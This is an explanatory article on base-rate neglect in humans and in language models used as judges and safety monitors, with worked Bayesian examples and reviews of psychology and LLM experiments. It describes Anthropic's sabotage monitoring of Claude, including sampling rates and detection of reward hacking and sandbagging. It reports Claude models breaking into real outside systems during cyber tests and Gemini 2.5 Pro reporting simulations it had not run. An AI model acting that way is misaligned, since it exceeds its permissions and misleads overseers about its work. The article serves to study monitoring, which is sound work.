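# Base-rate neglect in language models used as judges and safety monitors

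## Base rates, error rates and what a flag means

Base-rate neglect is the error of judging probability with too little weight on how common something is in general and too much on the details of the case at hand. A doctor makes this error when they take a positive test for a rare disease to mean that the patient is almost certainly ill. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least the early 1970s. It is now a concern in software too, because companies use large language models, programs that read and write text, to check other AI systems for misbehaviour that is usually rare. A model acts as a *judge* when it scores or classifies another system's output, and as a *monitor* when it watches a running system and flags suspect behaviour.

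The AI company Anthropic runs monitors of this kind over its internal use of its Claude models. Much of that use is agentic, with the model working alone for long stretches, running commands and editing files, and leaving a transcript of its reasoning and actions. These transcripts can be checked for sabotage, which Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) defines as an AI model using its access inside an organisation to tamper, on its own initiative, with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document of the same name, describes the monitoring that summer. Two monitors, both Claude models, read all of the traffic from some sources and as little as 0.02% from others. A second stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 transcripts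 a week go to human researchers.

What a researcher should make of any one of those 50 depends partly on numbers that appear nowhere in the transcript.

### The quantities involved

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in a population that have the property in question, before anyone examines a single case. It belongs to the population and changes when the population does. A search in 2026 gives an idea of how far. After discovering that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic went through roughly 481 million transcripts looking for more such cases. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search turned up the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. If it missed nothing, that is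 one incident per 120 million transcripts in the whole collection, and one per 2.3 million in the part that Claude reviewed. The incidents are the same four, but the base rate is some fifty times higher after the first pass. (These figures count only the gravest cases, and Anthropic cast its net wide on purpose.)

A monitor's *true-positive rate*, called recall in machine learning and sensitivity in medicine, is the share of bad cases that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Each rate is measured within one class of case, so neither changes just because bad cases become rarer. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured both by having language models read agent transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking (an agent cheating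 on the scoring of its task) and around 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). Pushing the models to catch more cases also produced more false alarms, since both rates usually rise when a monitor flags more readily.

The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. It tells us how many times more probable a flag is if the case is bad than if it is harmless, and so how strong the flag is as evidence. For the sandbagging result it is 80/5, or 16. But the researcher with the transcript wants to know the *precision*, which is the share of flagged cases that are bad.

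Bayes' rule connects them. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability before considering the evidence of the case, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. When all one knows about a transcript is the population it came from, the prior is the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

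log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In this form the base rate contributes a fixed amount, the same for every transcript in the population, however damning or innocent its contents.

### One million transcripts

Suppose agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. The monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. These invented numbers are generous to the monitor because they give a likelihood ratio of 90, compared with the 16 that Hall and Thompson's figures imply for sandbagging.

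| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises 10,890 flags, of which 900 are correct, a precision of about 8%. A team reading 50 flagged transcripts a week would need more than four years to review them all and would find about four real cases in a typical week.

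The odds form gives the same answer without the table. The prior odds of misbehaviour are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 90 gives 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11, which is again a probability of about 8%. The flag raises the probability of misbehaviour about eighty-fold, but from only 0.1%, so a flagged transcript is still more likely to be harmless than bad.

For half its flags to be right, the monitor would need a likelihood ratio of 999, because a precision of 50% means posterior odds of 1 to 1. If the true-positive rate stays at 90%, the false-positive rate has to fall from 1% to 0.9/999, or about 0.09%, which is an elevenfold improvement. The monitor would then raise 900 false flags alongside the 900 true ones. When bad transcripts are this rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Even a monitor that caught every bad transcript would have a precision of only 9% if it still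 flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the monitor classifies correctly, does not reflect any of this. It is 99.0% here, and would be 99.9% for a monitor that never flagged anything.

### Three errors with one name

People use "base-rate neglect" for at least three different mistakes in a setting like this one, and the remedies differ.

The judge itself can make the mistake. Many judges output a probability as well as a verdict. Suppose a judge reads a transcript whose contents carry a likelihood ratio of 90, and the prompt gives the base rate as 1 in 1,000. A judge that uses the base rate fully should answer about 8%. If it answers 99%, it has in effect assumed that bad and harmless transcripts are equally common, since even prior odds multiplied by 90 give a probability of 98.9%. Between the two lies partial use, and there is a convenient way to measure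 it. Show the judge the same transcript twice, changing only the stated base rate, and compute

base-rate weight = (change in the log odds of the judge's answer) ÷ (change in the log prior odds)

A weight of 1 means full use of the base rate, and 0 means total neglect. The likelihood ratio is the same in both versions and cancels, so the tester doesn't need to know how incriminating the transcript is. This matters in practice because nobody knows the likelihood ratio for realistic text.

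A designer can make a different mistake when reporting how well the monitor works. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does, because at 1 in 1,000, collecting 100 bad transcripts would mean labelling about 100,000. On a balanced set of 500 bad and 500 harmless transcripts, the same monitor produces 450 true flags and 5 false ones, so its precision is 98.9% and its accuracy 94.5%. Both figures are correct for the test set, but the designer neglects the base rate by offering them as a forecast for a million real transcripts, where the precision will be 8%. True-positive and false-positive rates carry over much better, as long as the bad and harmless cases in use resemble those in the test.

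*Calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also depends on the population. A judge that assigns a probability of 99% to every transcript it flags is almost perfectly calibrated on the balanced set, but the same judge is badly overconfident on the million transcripts.

The person who reads a flag can also neglect the base rate. An engineer who knows that the monitor flags only 1% of harmless transcripts may see a flag and conclude that the transcript is 99% likely to be bad. This confuses the share of harmless transcripts that get flagged (1%) with the share of flagged transcripts that are harmless (92%). Even if the judge and its designer did their jobs well, an engineer who reasons this way will accuse the wrong agent about eleven times out of twelve.

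A long list of false alarms does not by itself show that a judge neglected the base rate. Suppose an ideal judge gives each of the 10,890 flagged transcripts the correct probability of 8%, and the system's operators have asked to see everything above 5%. The list will have a precision of 8% even though the judge made no error. The operators may well want such a list if missing one act of sabotage is far worse than reading eleven harmless transcripts. Conversely, a judge that ignores base rates can have excellent precision where misbehaviour is common or the evidence is overwhelming.

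Precision is also a poor test for neglect because a judge can ignore the base rate and still rank transcripts correctly. Within one population, a judge that wholly ignores the base rate is wrong by the same amount, in log odds, on every transcript, so its ranking matches that of an ideal judge. If the operators adjust the threshold to compensate, both judges flag exactly the same transcripts and so have the same precision. Distinguishing them requires examining the probabilities they give, preferably as the base rate changes.

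### The lawyer-engineer experiment

Psychologists first measured base-rate neglect in people by changing the base rate and keeping the evidence the same. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 volunteers that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, which they were told had been drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a 45-year-old married man with four children who is careful and conservative, has no interest in politics, and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

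The experiment doesn't require knowing the likelihood ratio of Jack's hobbies, which nobody can state. The prior odds that he is an engineer are 70/30 in one group and 30/70 in the other. Both groups read the same description, so their posterior odds should differ by a factor of (7/3)/(3/7), or 5.44, whatever the description is. If people told of 30 engineers think a man is 50% likely to be an engineer, people told of 70 should put the probability at 84%.

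The average answers were 50% and 55%. The difference was too large to be explained by chance, but far smaller than Bayes' rule requires. It corresponds to a base-rate weight of about 0.12, which is a rough figure because it uses group averages instead of each person's answers.

When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the volunteers correctly answered 30% and 70%, so they had understood the numbers and could use them. They were also asked about Dick, a 30-year-old of high ability, married without children and well liked by his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to give no hint of his profession, and the volunteers evidently agreed that it gave none, because the median answer was 50% in both groups. But a description with no information in it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the base rate where it was. The volunteers instead replaced the base rate with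 an even chance, although they had used it correctly when they had no description.

Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how likely a case is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. Jack resembles the popular picture of an engineer equally well whether there are 30 engineers in the pool or 70, so a judgment based on resemblance ignores the base rate. Dick resembles an engineer about as much as he resembles a lawyer, so people judge him 50% likely to be an engineer.

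Their main direct evidence for this came from a separate study about a graduate student called Tom W. A character sketch described him as orderly, rather dull in his writing, fond of science-fiction imagery and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to their typical students. A second group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them. The average likelihood ranks had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity ranks and −0.65 with the estimated sizes of the fields. Over 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although another group had estimated that 7% of all graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The psychology students also had little faith in the sketch, which supposedly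 came from projective personality tests. Their median guess was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time.

Neglect and representativeness are separate claims. Experiments can measure how little weight people give a base rate, and judging by resemblance is one possible cause. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) proposes another, that whether people use a base rate may depend on how they picture the problem. It identifies random sampling as the crucial feature of the lawyer-engineer task. The figure of 30 in 100 is the right prior for Jack only if someone drew his description at random, so a volunteer who suspects that the experimenters picked Jack for his hobbies has a reason to discount it. A monitor has the same reason to discount the base rate for a whole collection of transcripts if it reads only those selected by an earlier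 filter. The wording of the base rate may also matter, and a long line of experiments has studied this using a problem about a taxicab in an accident.

In a much larger recent replication, people used the base rate a good deal more. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four waves, including the lawyer-engineer problem with only the description of Jack. Participants told there were 30 engineers gave an average probability of 52% that he was an engineer, and those told there were 70 gave 68%. The results were nearly the same when the same people answered again a few weeks later.

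| | Answer at base rate 30% | Answer at base rate 70% | Answer Bayes' rule requires at 70%, given the answer at 30% | Base-rate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, five descriptions | 50% | 55% | 84% | 0.12 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first wave | 52% | 68% | 86% | 0.39 |
| Toubia and colleagues, fourth wave | 52% | 71% | 86% | 0.46 |

(The last two columns are calculations from the group averages.)

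Toubia and colleagues list this as the only one of their eleven between-subject experiments, which compare separate groups of people, that failed to reproduce the known result. They took that result to be no difference between the groups, which slightly overstates what Kahneman and Tversky found. It seems fairer to say that both studies found partial use of the base rate, very slight in 1973 and somewhat under half of what Bayes' rule requires in 2025. The comparison is loose because the older averages cover five descriptions and the newer ones cover only Jack's. Group averages also don't show how individuals used the base rate. A weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone partly adjusted for it, or that some people gave the base rate itself, 30% or 70%, as their answer while others ignored it.

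So even people don't neglect base rates completely, and it is a poor default to assume that language models do. Toubia and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer the same question while imitating each of their respondents, and its answers also differed between the two base rates. But imitating a particular person is a different task from judging, which requires the model to give its own best estimate.

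## Experiments on whether language models use a stated base rate

The lawyer-engineer experiment is easy to run on a language model. The experimenter gives the model a description and a base rate, then changes only the base rate and measures how far the model's answer moves. Li and Rui ran this experiment in the summer of 2024 on the leading models of the time (*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, 2024). Those models are now several generations old, but the design is still the clearest one for this question. It was one of a series of three tests that gave the models progressively less of the information that Bayes' rule needs.

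### When the prompt supplies every number

In the *structured* test, fifteen models answered sixteen probability puzzles, most of them adapted from the psychology literature. In one puzzle, someone attacks a person from behind at night in a city where 15% of people are 185 cm or taller. A witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says the attacker was that tall. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the probability that the attacker was that tall is 41%.

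The five strongest models gave this answer 96% of the time, a middle group 67%, and a group of small or outdated models 11%. Li and Rui put the figure for people below 35%. The stronger models also used a base rate correctly when it was given on its own. When told that 20% of people don't remember ever dreaming, and that this has no bearing on whom they marry, these models always gave a 20% chance that the wife of a man who doesn't remember ever dreaming doesn't either.

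This is mostly a test of arithmetic. It shows that the better models of 2024 could apply Bayes' rule to numbers in a prompt. But a model that judges real text never receives a likelihood ratio. At best it gets the base rate as a number and the evidence as prose, and has to estimate how strong the evidence is.

### A stated base rate and a description

In the *semi-structured* test, six models were told that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, and had written a description of each. In another version, the numbers were reversed. The models then read one description, supposedly chosen at random, and gave the probability that the man described, Jason, was a computer scientist.

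Li and Rui wrote three descriptions of Jason. A bland one gives his age and marital status and describes him as able, motivated and well liked. Another describes him as a careful, conservative father of five who enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles and doesn't like drawing or writing. The third describes him as a creative, emotional person who likes travel and reading and isn't very technical.

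As in the lawyer-engineer experiment, the strength of the evidence cancels out. However strongly a model weighs Jason's hobbies, its odds that he is a computer scientist should be nine times higher when there are 75 computer scientists than when there are 25, because (75/25) ÷ (25/75) = 9. The base-rate weight is the logarithm of the model's actual odds ratio, divided by log 9.

For the description of the keen coder, GPT-4o's estimate of the probability was 74% when there were 25 computer scientists and 78% when there were 75. Given the first estimate, the second should have been 96%. The observed odds ratio was 1.25, so the weight is log 1.25 ÷ log 9, or about 0.10.

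| | Bland description: odds ratio | Computer-science description: answers at 25% and 75% | Odds ratio | Base-rate weight | Humanities description: odds ratio | Base-rate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.00 | 74%, 78% | 1.25 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 79%, 82% | 1.18 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 65%, 76% | 1.68 | 0.24 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 76%, 89% | 2.58 | 0.43 | 1.28 | 0.11 |
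| Mistral Large | 3.00 | 77%, 84% | 1.62 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.00 | 83%, 88% | 1.52 | 0.19 | 1.60 | 0.21 |
| People (base rates 30% and 70%) | 2.25 | 67%, 81% | 2.02 | 0.41 | 1.99 | 0.41 |

(The odds ratios and answers are Li and Rui's averages over repeated questions. The weights are calculations from their ratios, using a required ratio of 9 for the models and 5.44 for people.)

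On these figures, people gave the base rate about four times as much weight as GPT-4o did, but the comparison is rough. The human row combines Kahneman and Tversky's original results with later replications, which used different descriptions and base rates. Taking logarithms corrects for the difference in base rates only if people give 25% and 75% the same weight as 30% and 70%. The human figures are also group averages, whereas each model row describes a single system.

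Comparing the columns supports a safer conclusion. People gave the base rate a little under half its proper weight whether the description was bland (0.48) or stereotyped (0.41). Four of the six models gave it essentially full weight with a bland description and almost none with a stereotyped one. They seem to have repeated the number in the prompt when Jason resembled nobody in particular and judged by resemblance when he fitted a stereotype, never combining the two. This pattern would be a problem for a monitor, because the base rate matters most when a transcript looks like sabotage.

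### "Indicate" and "compute"

The prompt in this test ended with an instruction to "indicate" the probability and reply in a fixed format with room for one number. Li and Rui found that changing "indicate" to "compute" led GPT-4o to work through Bayes' rule step by step. Its answers for the keen coder became 67% and 95%, which give an odds ratio of 9.98 and a base-rate weight of 1.05. Its answers for the humanities description became 8% and 41%, which give an odds ratio of 8.51 and a base-rate weight of 0.97. Keeping "indicate" but asking for a "posterior probability" or a "posterior" worked about as well.

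The answers also show how strong GPT-4o took the evidence to be. When the prompt said "compute", both of its answers about the keen coder imply a likelihood ratio of about 6. When the prompt said "indicate", its answers to the same description imply a ratio of 8.5 at the low base rate and 1.2 at the high one, so they can't both reflect a single view of what Jason's hobbies indicate. GPT-4o therefore had the base rate, knew Bayes' rule and could form a consistent view of the evidence, but it combined them only when the wording suggested a calculation.

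Li and Rui report this change for GPT-4o only. It was also much less effective when the prompt contained no base rate, as in their *unstructured* test.

### When the model has to recall the base rate

One test is a version of the Tom W. study. It describes Adam, an American graduate student who is curious about plants, loves animals, enjoys puzzles and is good with abstract ideas. The models estimated the probability that he studied agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate questions, they estimated each field's share of all graduate students and how similar Adam was to the students in that field.

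GPT-4o estimated that 2–4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science and 17–20% were in business. It nevertheless gave Adam a 44–70% chance of being in agricultural and veterinary science and about a 10% chance of being in business. Across the five models in this test, the rank correlation between a field's estimated size and Adam's probability of being in it ranged from −0.90 to −0.84. The correlation between that probability and his similarity to the field's students ranged from 0.87 to 0.94.

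These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rests on twelve averages from only three fields, and Li and Rui wrote the sketch to fit the smallest field. Even someone who uses Bayes' rule perfectly will produce a negative correlation if they take a love of animals as strong enough evidence for veterinary science.

Li and Rui respond that the evidence was weak according to the models' own estimates. GPT-4o gave a sketch like Adam's an 81% chance of fitting a student in agricultural and veterinary science and a 75% chance of fitting any other student, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. But these estimates contradict the ones it gave for business, which were 20% for business students and 15% for everyone else. Students outside agriculture and students outside business are mostly the same people, so the sketch can't fit 75% of one group and 15% of the other. The models' stated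 likelihoods are therefore a poor guide to how informative the sketch is.

Still, GPT-4o moved from a base rate of 4% to a probability of 62% when it considered all three fields together, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 40. That seems high when the evidence is a fondness for plants and animals. It seems likely that GPT-4o neglected the base rate to some extent, but nobody can say how much.

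Li and Rui also tested GPT-4o with four rewordings of the prompt that put increasing emphasis on Bayes' rule. With the first three, GPT-4o mentioned the rule but still judged by resemblance. With the fourth, it did the calculation but put the share of agricultural students at 10–30%, several times the estimate it had given when asked directly. This is a good reason to state the base rate in the prompt when it is known.

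### Newer models, with and without reasoning

If the word "compute" helped because it made GPT-4o work through the problem before answering, newer *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps by default, should use base rates much better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It tests whether models can update probabilities correctly in a made-up branch of biology called ProteinWorld.

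Each ProteinWorld problem has eight classes of protein and six possible laboratory experiments, all with invented names. The model receives a prior probability for each class, the exact formulas that link classes to experimental results, and the results so far. It must give the probability of each class and choose the next experiment. Over 40 runs, Filbry and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

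Five open models, which output only probabilities without reasoning first, all did badly on the test. The newer ones often gave the right class the highest probability, but that probability was far too high or too low. In the end, the models' probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent.

Three of the five models (two versions of Google's Gemma 4, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6) also have a reasoning mode. With reasoning on, their divergence fell almost to zero, and the larger Gemma model matched the exact agent throughout. The remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

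Changing one setting produced this large improvement in the same models. But ProteinWorld is much more like the puzzle about the tall attacker than the Jason test, because the prompt supplies every formula. Filbry and colleagues also never varied the prior by itself, so we can't calculate a base-rate weight from their results. A model does have to use the prior in the prompt to match the exact answer, though an even prior would make that easy.

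In a harder version of the task, the likelihoods have no exact formula and the model has to approximate them. Reasoning alone was not enough to match the exact agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but then either made crude approximations or reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could execute Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the exact agent again. A monitor reading a transcript is in a worse position, because there is no formula for how often an honest agent deletes a log file, and so nothing to simulate.

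None of these experiments repeats the Jason test on a reasoning model from 2026. Such a model would probably pass, because GPT-4o needed only a one-word hint and newer models do the calculation without a hint. It is less clear whether the model would use a base rate given in one line of a long prompt that doesn't look like a probability exercise.

Tests of whether a model's probabilities agree with one another don't settle whether it uses a stated base rate. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about politics that people had already answered. They checked for three errors: judging "A and B" more probable than A alone (the conjunction fallacy), judging "A or B" less probable than A alone, and giving an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 100%. GPT-5 was more consistent than people.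 It sometimes made the first two errors, but it never judged "A and B" more probable than either A or B alone in the same case, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%.

A model can be consistent in this way and still ignore the base rate entirely. For example, it would pass every test of opposites if it gave Jason a 78% chance of being a computer scientist and a 22% chance of being in the humanities, regardless of the base rate.

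Models that answer consistently within one conversation may not do so across several. When Filbry and colleagues asked three models related forecasting questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers broke a basic law of probability in nearly every comparison. When the questions were in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma. Base-rate tests compare answers from separate conversations, and a monitor that starts a new conversation for each transcript works under the same conditions.

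### Too much weight on the prior

A judge can also make the opposite error and give the evidence too little weight relative to the prior. In monitoring, a judge that makes this error misses real cases. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of 90, a judge that makes only half the required change in log odds will output a probability just under 1% instead of the correct 8%.

The base-rate weight doesn't detect whether a judge ignores the evidence. A judge that repeated the base rate regardless of how Jason was described would answer 25% and 75%, which gives an odds ratio of 9 and a perfect weight of 1. Detecting this error requires an experiment that keeps the base rate the same and changes the evidence by a known amount. GPT-4o didn't just repeat the base rate in the Jason test, since with 25 computer scientists in the pool its answers ranged from 24% to 74% depending on the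 description.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports a mild form of base-rate neglect. Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

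In at least 99% of the trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, the person who operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior. When the models gave this estimate before their other answers, Claude put the probability that the person was the doctor at 100% in all 210 trials. When the question about nurses came last, Claude's median answer was 95%. GPT-4o also tended to answer below the 100% that its own estimates implied. As with "compute", the models used a figure better after writing it down.

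The evidence in this experiment is nearly conclusive, so a judge that neglects the base rate and one that uses it fully should both end up at 100%. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models reason roughly as well as people do. That may be true, but the doctor problem is too easy to show how much weight the models give a base rate or whether they use it well.

Vitali and Banaji's main finding concerns how models judge somebody else's use of a base rate. In this experiment, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people gave this statement median ratings of 3 to 4, GPT-4o gave it 2 and Claude gave it 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used similar base rates in a question about pilots. The charge is weaker than it seems,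 because the models maintained in the earlier study that nurses never perform surgery. If that is true, both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong, so a consistent judge would give the statement a low rating for accuracy. The experiment would be more convincing if the evidence left some doubt about who was a doctor, so that the base rate still mattered.

### What the test items measure

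Many of these puzzles are famous, and models have probably seen them in training along with the answers. The story of the tall attacker is new, but it keeps the numbers of the well-known taxicab problem (85%, 15% and a witness who is right 80% of the time), so a model could answer correctly by remembering "41%". The descriptions of Jason also stay close to the originals. The Jason who is a keen coder is the same age as Kahneman and Tversky's Jack, with one more child and a similar taste for mathematical puzzles, and the bland Jason is almost identical to their Dick.

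Memorisation can explain the successes better than the failures. A model that recognised the lawyer-engineer problem would presumably also have been trained on accounts of the mistake people make in it, and should have done better than a weight of 0.10. It might instead have learned to copy the mistake, but then it should also have answered as people do for the bland description. Memorisation is not a concern for the ProteinWorld results, because Filbry and colleagues generated new worlds with invented vocabulary and random parameters.

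Wrong answers can also have different causes. On the attacker puzzle, a model that answers 80% has ignored the base rate, one that answers 15% has ignored the witness, and one that answers 47% has probably made an arithmetic error. Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish these mistakes. Li and Rui say that the weaker models often miscalculated or misunderstood the question, so their low scores on the structured test don't measure neglect. This problem affects the Jason test much less. Random errors would scatter the answers, but six models gave nearly the same answer at two very different base rates.

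Sometimes a model is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. One version of the attacker puzzle adds a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says the attacker was short. Li and Rui's key still gives 41%. If the witnesses err independently, the second statement multiplies the odds by 30/70, and the correct probability is 23%. The strongest models were marked wrong on this item 61% of the time, their worst result in the test, but a model had to disregard the second witness to be marked right.

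Broader surveys of bias in language models tend to include base rates as one item among many, which makes their results hard to use. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran sixteen classic experiments on twelve models. Their item labelled "base rate neglect" comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus never did. It gave the typical human answer 10% of the time and some other answer the rest of the time.

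All four models were also in the Jason test, where none came close to fully using the base rate when the description was stereotyped. The results probably differ because of the items and the scoring. Bini and colleagues sort each answer into rational, human-like or other, which doesn't measure how far an answer moves when the base rate changes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pool results even more broadly in *CogBias*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of prompts, one with and one without a cue meant to trigger a bias, and found average shifts of 3 to 8 percentage points across a group of thirty "judgment" biases. The group includes base-rate errors, but the average doesn't show the size of the shift for those errors alone.

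Some of these shifts may not be errors. In one example, the model estimates the chance that a company's new line of green cleaning products will succeed, and the "biased" prompt adds that a competitor recently succeeded with a similar line. That is relevant evidence, and a sensible forecaster would raise the estimate somewhat. But Huang and colleagues count an answer as correct when it matches the one given without the extra information.

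Instructions did little to correct the biases in either survey. Telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to Bini and colleagues' questions about beliefs by only about 3 percentage points. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, warnings to think carefully and stick to the facts made the judgment biases slightly worse. These averages cover many biases besides base-rate neglect, but they suggest that "compute" may work better than a general appeal to be rational because it tells the model to do a specific calculation.

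### Does preference training cause the neglect?

Li and Rui suggest that the neglect comes from the way companies train models on human preferences. In the usual method, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company then trains a *reward model* to give the chosen response a higher score, and trains the language model to produce responses that score well. For each pair, the reward model's training minimises

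loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other.

Li and Rui point out that each comparison contains exactly one good response and one bad one, however common each kind is in the world. Training therefore rewards attention to the features that distinguish the two and gives no information about how often either occurs. They think this habit carries over to the language model, which comes to judge by resemblance. Models also see many worked probability exercises during training, and learn to apply Bayes' rule to anything that looks like one.

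The part about exercises fits the results well. Models calculated when a prompt supplied all the numbers or used a textbook word like "posterior", and mostly didn't otherwise. The part about preference training has much less evidence. Li and Rui offer it as an untested conjecture, and every model in their experiments had already been through training of this general kind, so they had no model without it for comparison.

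The argument also uses "base rate" in two senses. The loss leaves out how common good and bad responses are. In the Jason test, the base rate is the share of computer scientists in a pool, a figure given in the prompt. If the people comparing responses preferred those that used this figure correctly, training with the same loss would teach the model to use it.

Some other results count mildly against the conjecture. Bini and colleagues found that, on questions about beliefs, newer models gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than older ones, although they describe the newer models as relying more on preference training. Only one of those ten questions was about base rates. In ProteinWorld, the same trained model did badly when it answered at once and almost perfectly when it reasoned first. Preference training might still explain how a model answers without reasoning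 first, but it evidently doesn't remove the ability to do better.

A simpler explanation is that models learn from text written by people, who also judge by resemblance. Anyone with access to an open model's intermediate versions could test the two explanations by measuring the base-rate weight in the Jason test before and after preference training. The weight should fall if preference training causes the neglect, but it should already be low before that stage if the neglect comes from human text.

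## Causal and other ways of stating a base rate

Every base rate in the experiments so far was a head count, such as 70 engineers among 100 men or 75 computer scientists among 100 professors. In the 1970s psychologists found that people give a base rate much more weight when its wording suggests a cause. By 1988, according to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the central question had shifted from whether people neglect base rates to when and why they do. If language models respond to causal wording in the same way, an operator could change how well a monitor uses a base rate by rewriting one sentence of its prompt.

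### The cab problem

Two companies run the cabs in a city. Green has 85% of them and Blue has 15%. A cab is in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness says it was Blue. A court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

As in Li and Rui's attacker puzzle, prior odds of 15 to 85 and a likelihood ratio of 4 give a 41% probability that the witness is right when he says "Blue". In 100 such accidents, he would say "Blue" about 29 times, 12 of them correctly and 17 incorrectly.

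*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that people usually answer 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the base rate. When the problem leaves out the witness, almost everyone answers 15%, so they understand the base rate. Changing whether the base rate comes before or after the witness makes little difference, and neither does replacing the percentages with phrases like "the great majority".

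The causal version changes one sentence. The companies are now about the same size, but Green cabs are in 85% of the city's cab accidents and Blue cabs in 15%. The calculation is the same, but the median answer falls to 60%. *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1977), an earlier report, gives a median of 55%. In that report, the share of people answering 80% fell from 45% to 18%, but the share answering 15% rose from 7% to 18%, so the new wording also led some people to make the opposite error of ignoring the witness.

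Tversky and Kahneman call a base rate *causal* if it suggests something that makes each particular case more likely to turn out one way, and *incidental* if it doesn't. The number of Green cabs in a city is incidental, because it doesn't suggest that any of them is dangerous. But if two fleets are the same size and Green cabs have far more accidents, people infer that Green drivers are more reckless, and they apply that inference to every Green cab.

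The two versions are equivalent only if a Green cab and a Blue cab are equally likely to crash in the first version. Someone who suspects that the smaller company has worse drivers has a reason to discount the fleet sizes. But an answer of 80% would be justified only if a Blue cab were 5.7 times as likely to crash as a Green one, and nothing in the problem suggests that.

The pattern also appears in problems without a witness. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, told people that 80% of young adults are married and that the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. Single people therefore account for 43% of suicides, but the median answer was 75%, which is what the 3 to 1 ratio gives without the base rate. Tversky and Kahneman wrote a causal version, in which girls make 80% of suicide attempts and attempts by boys are three times as likely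 to be fatal. The chance that a person who died was a boy is again 43%, and this time the median answer was 50%.

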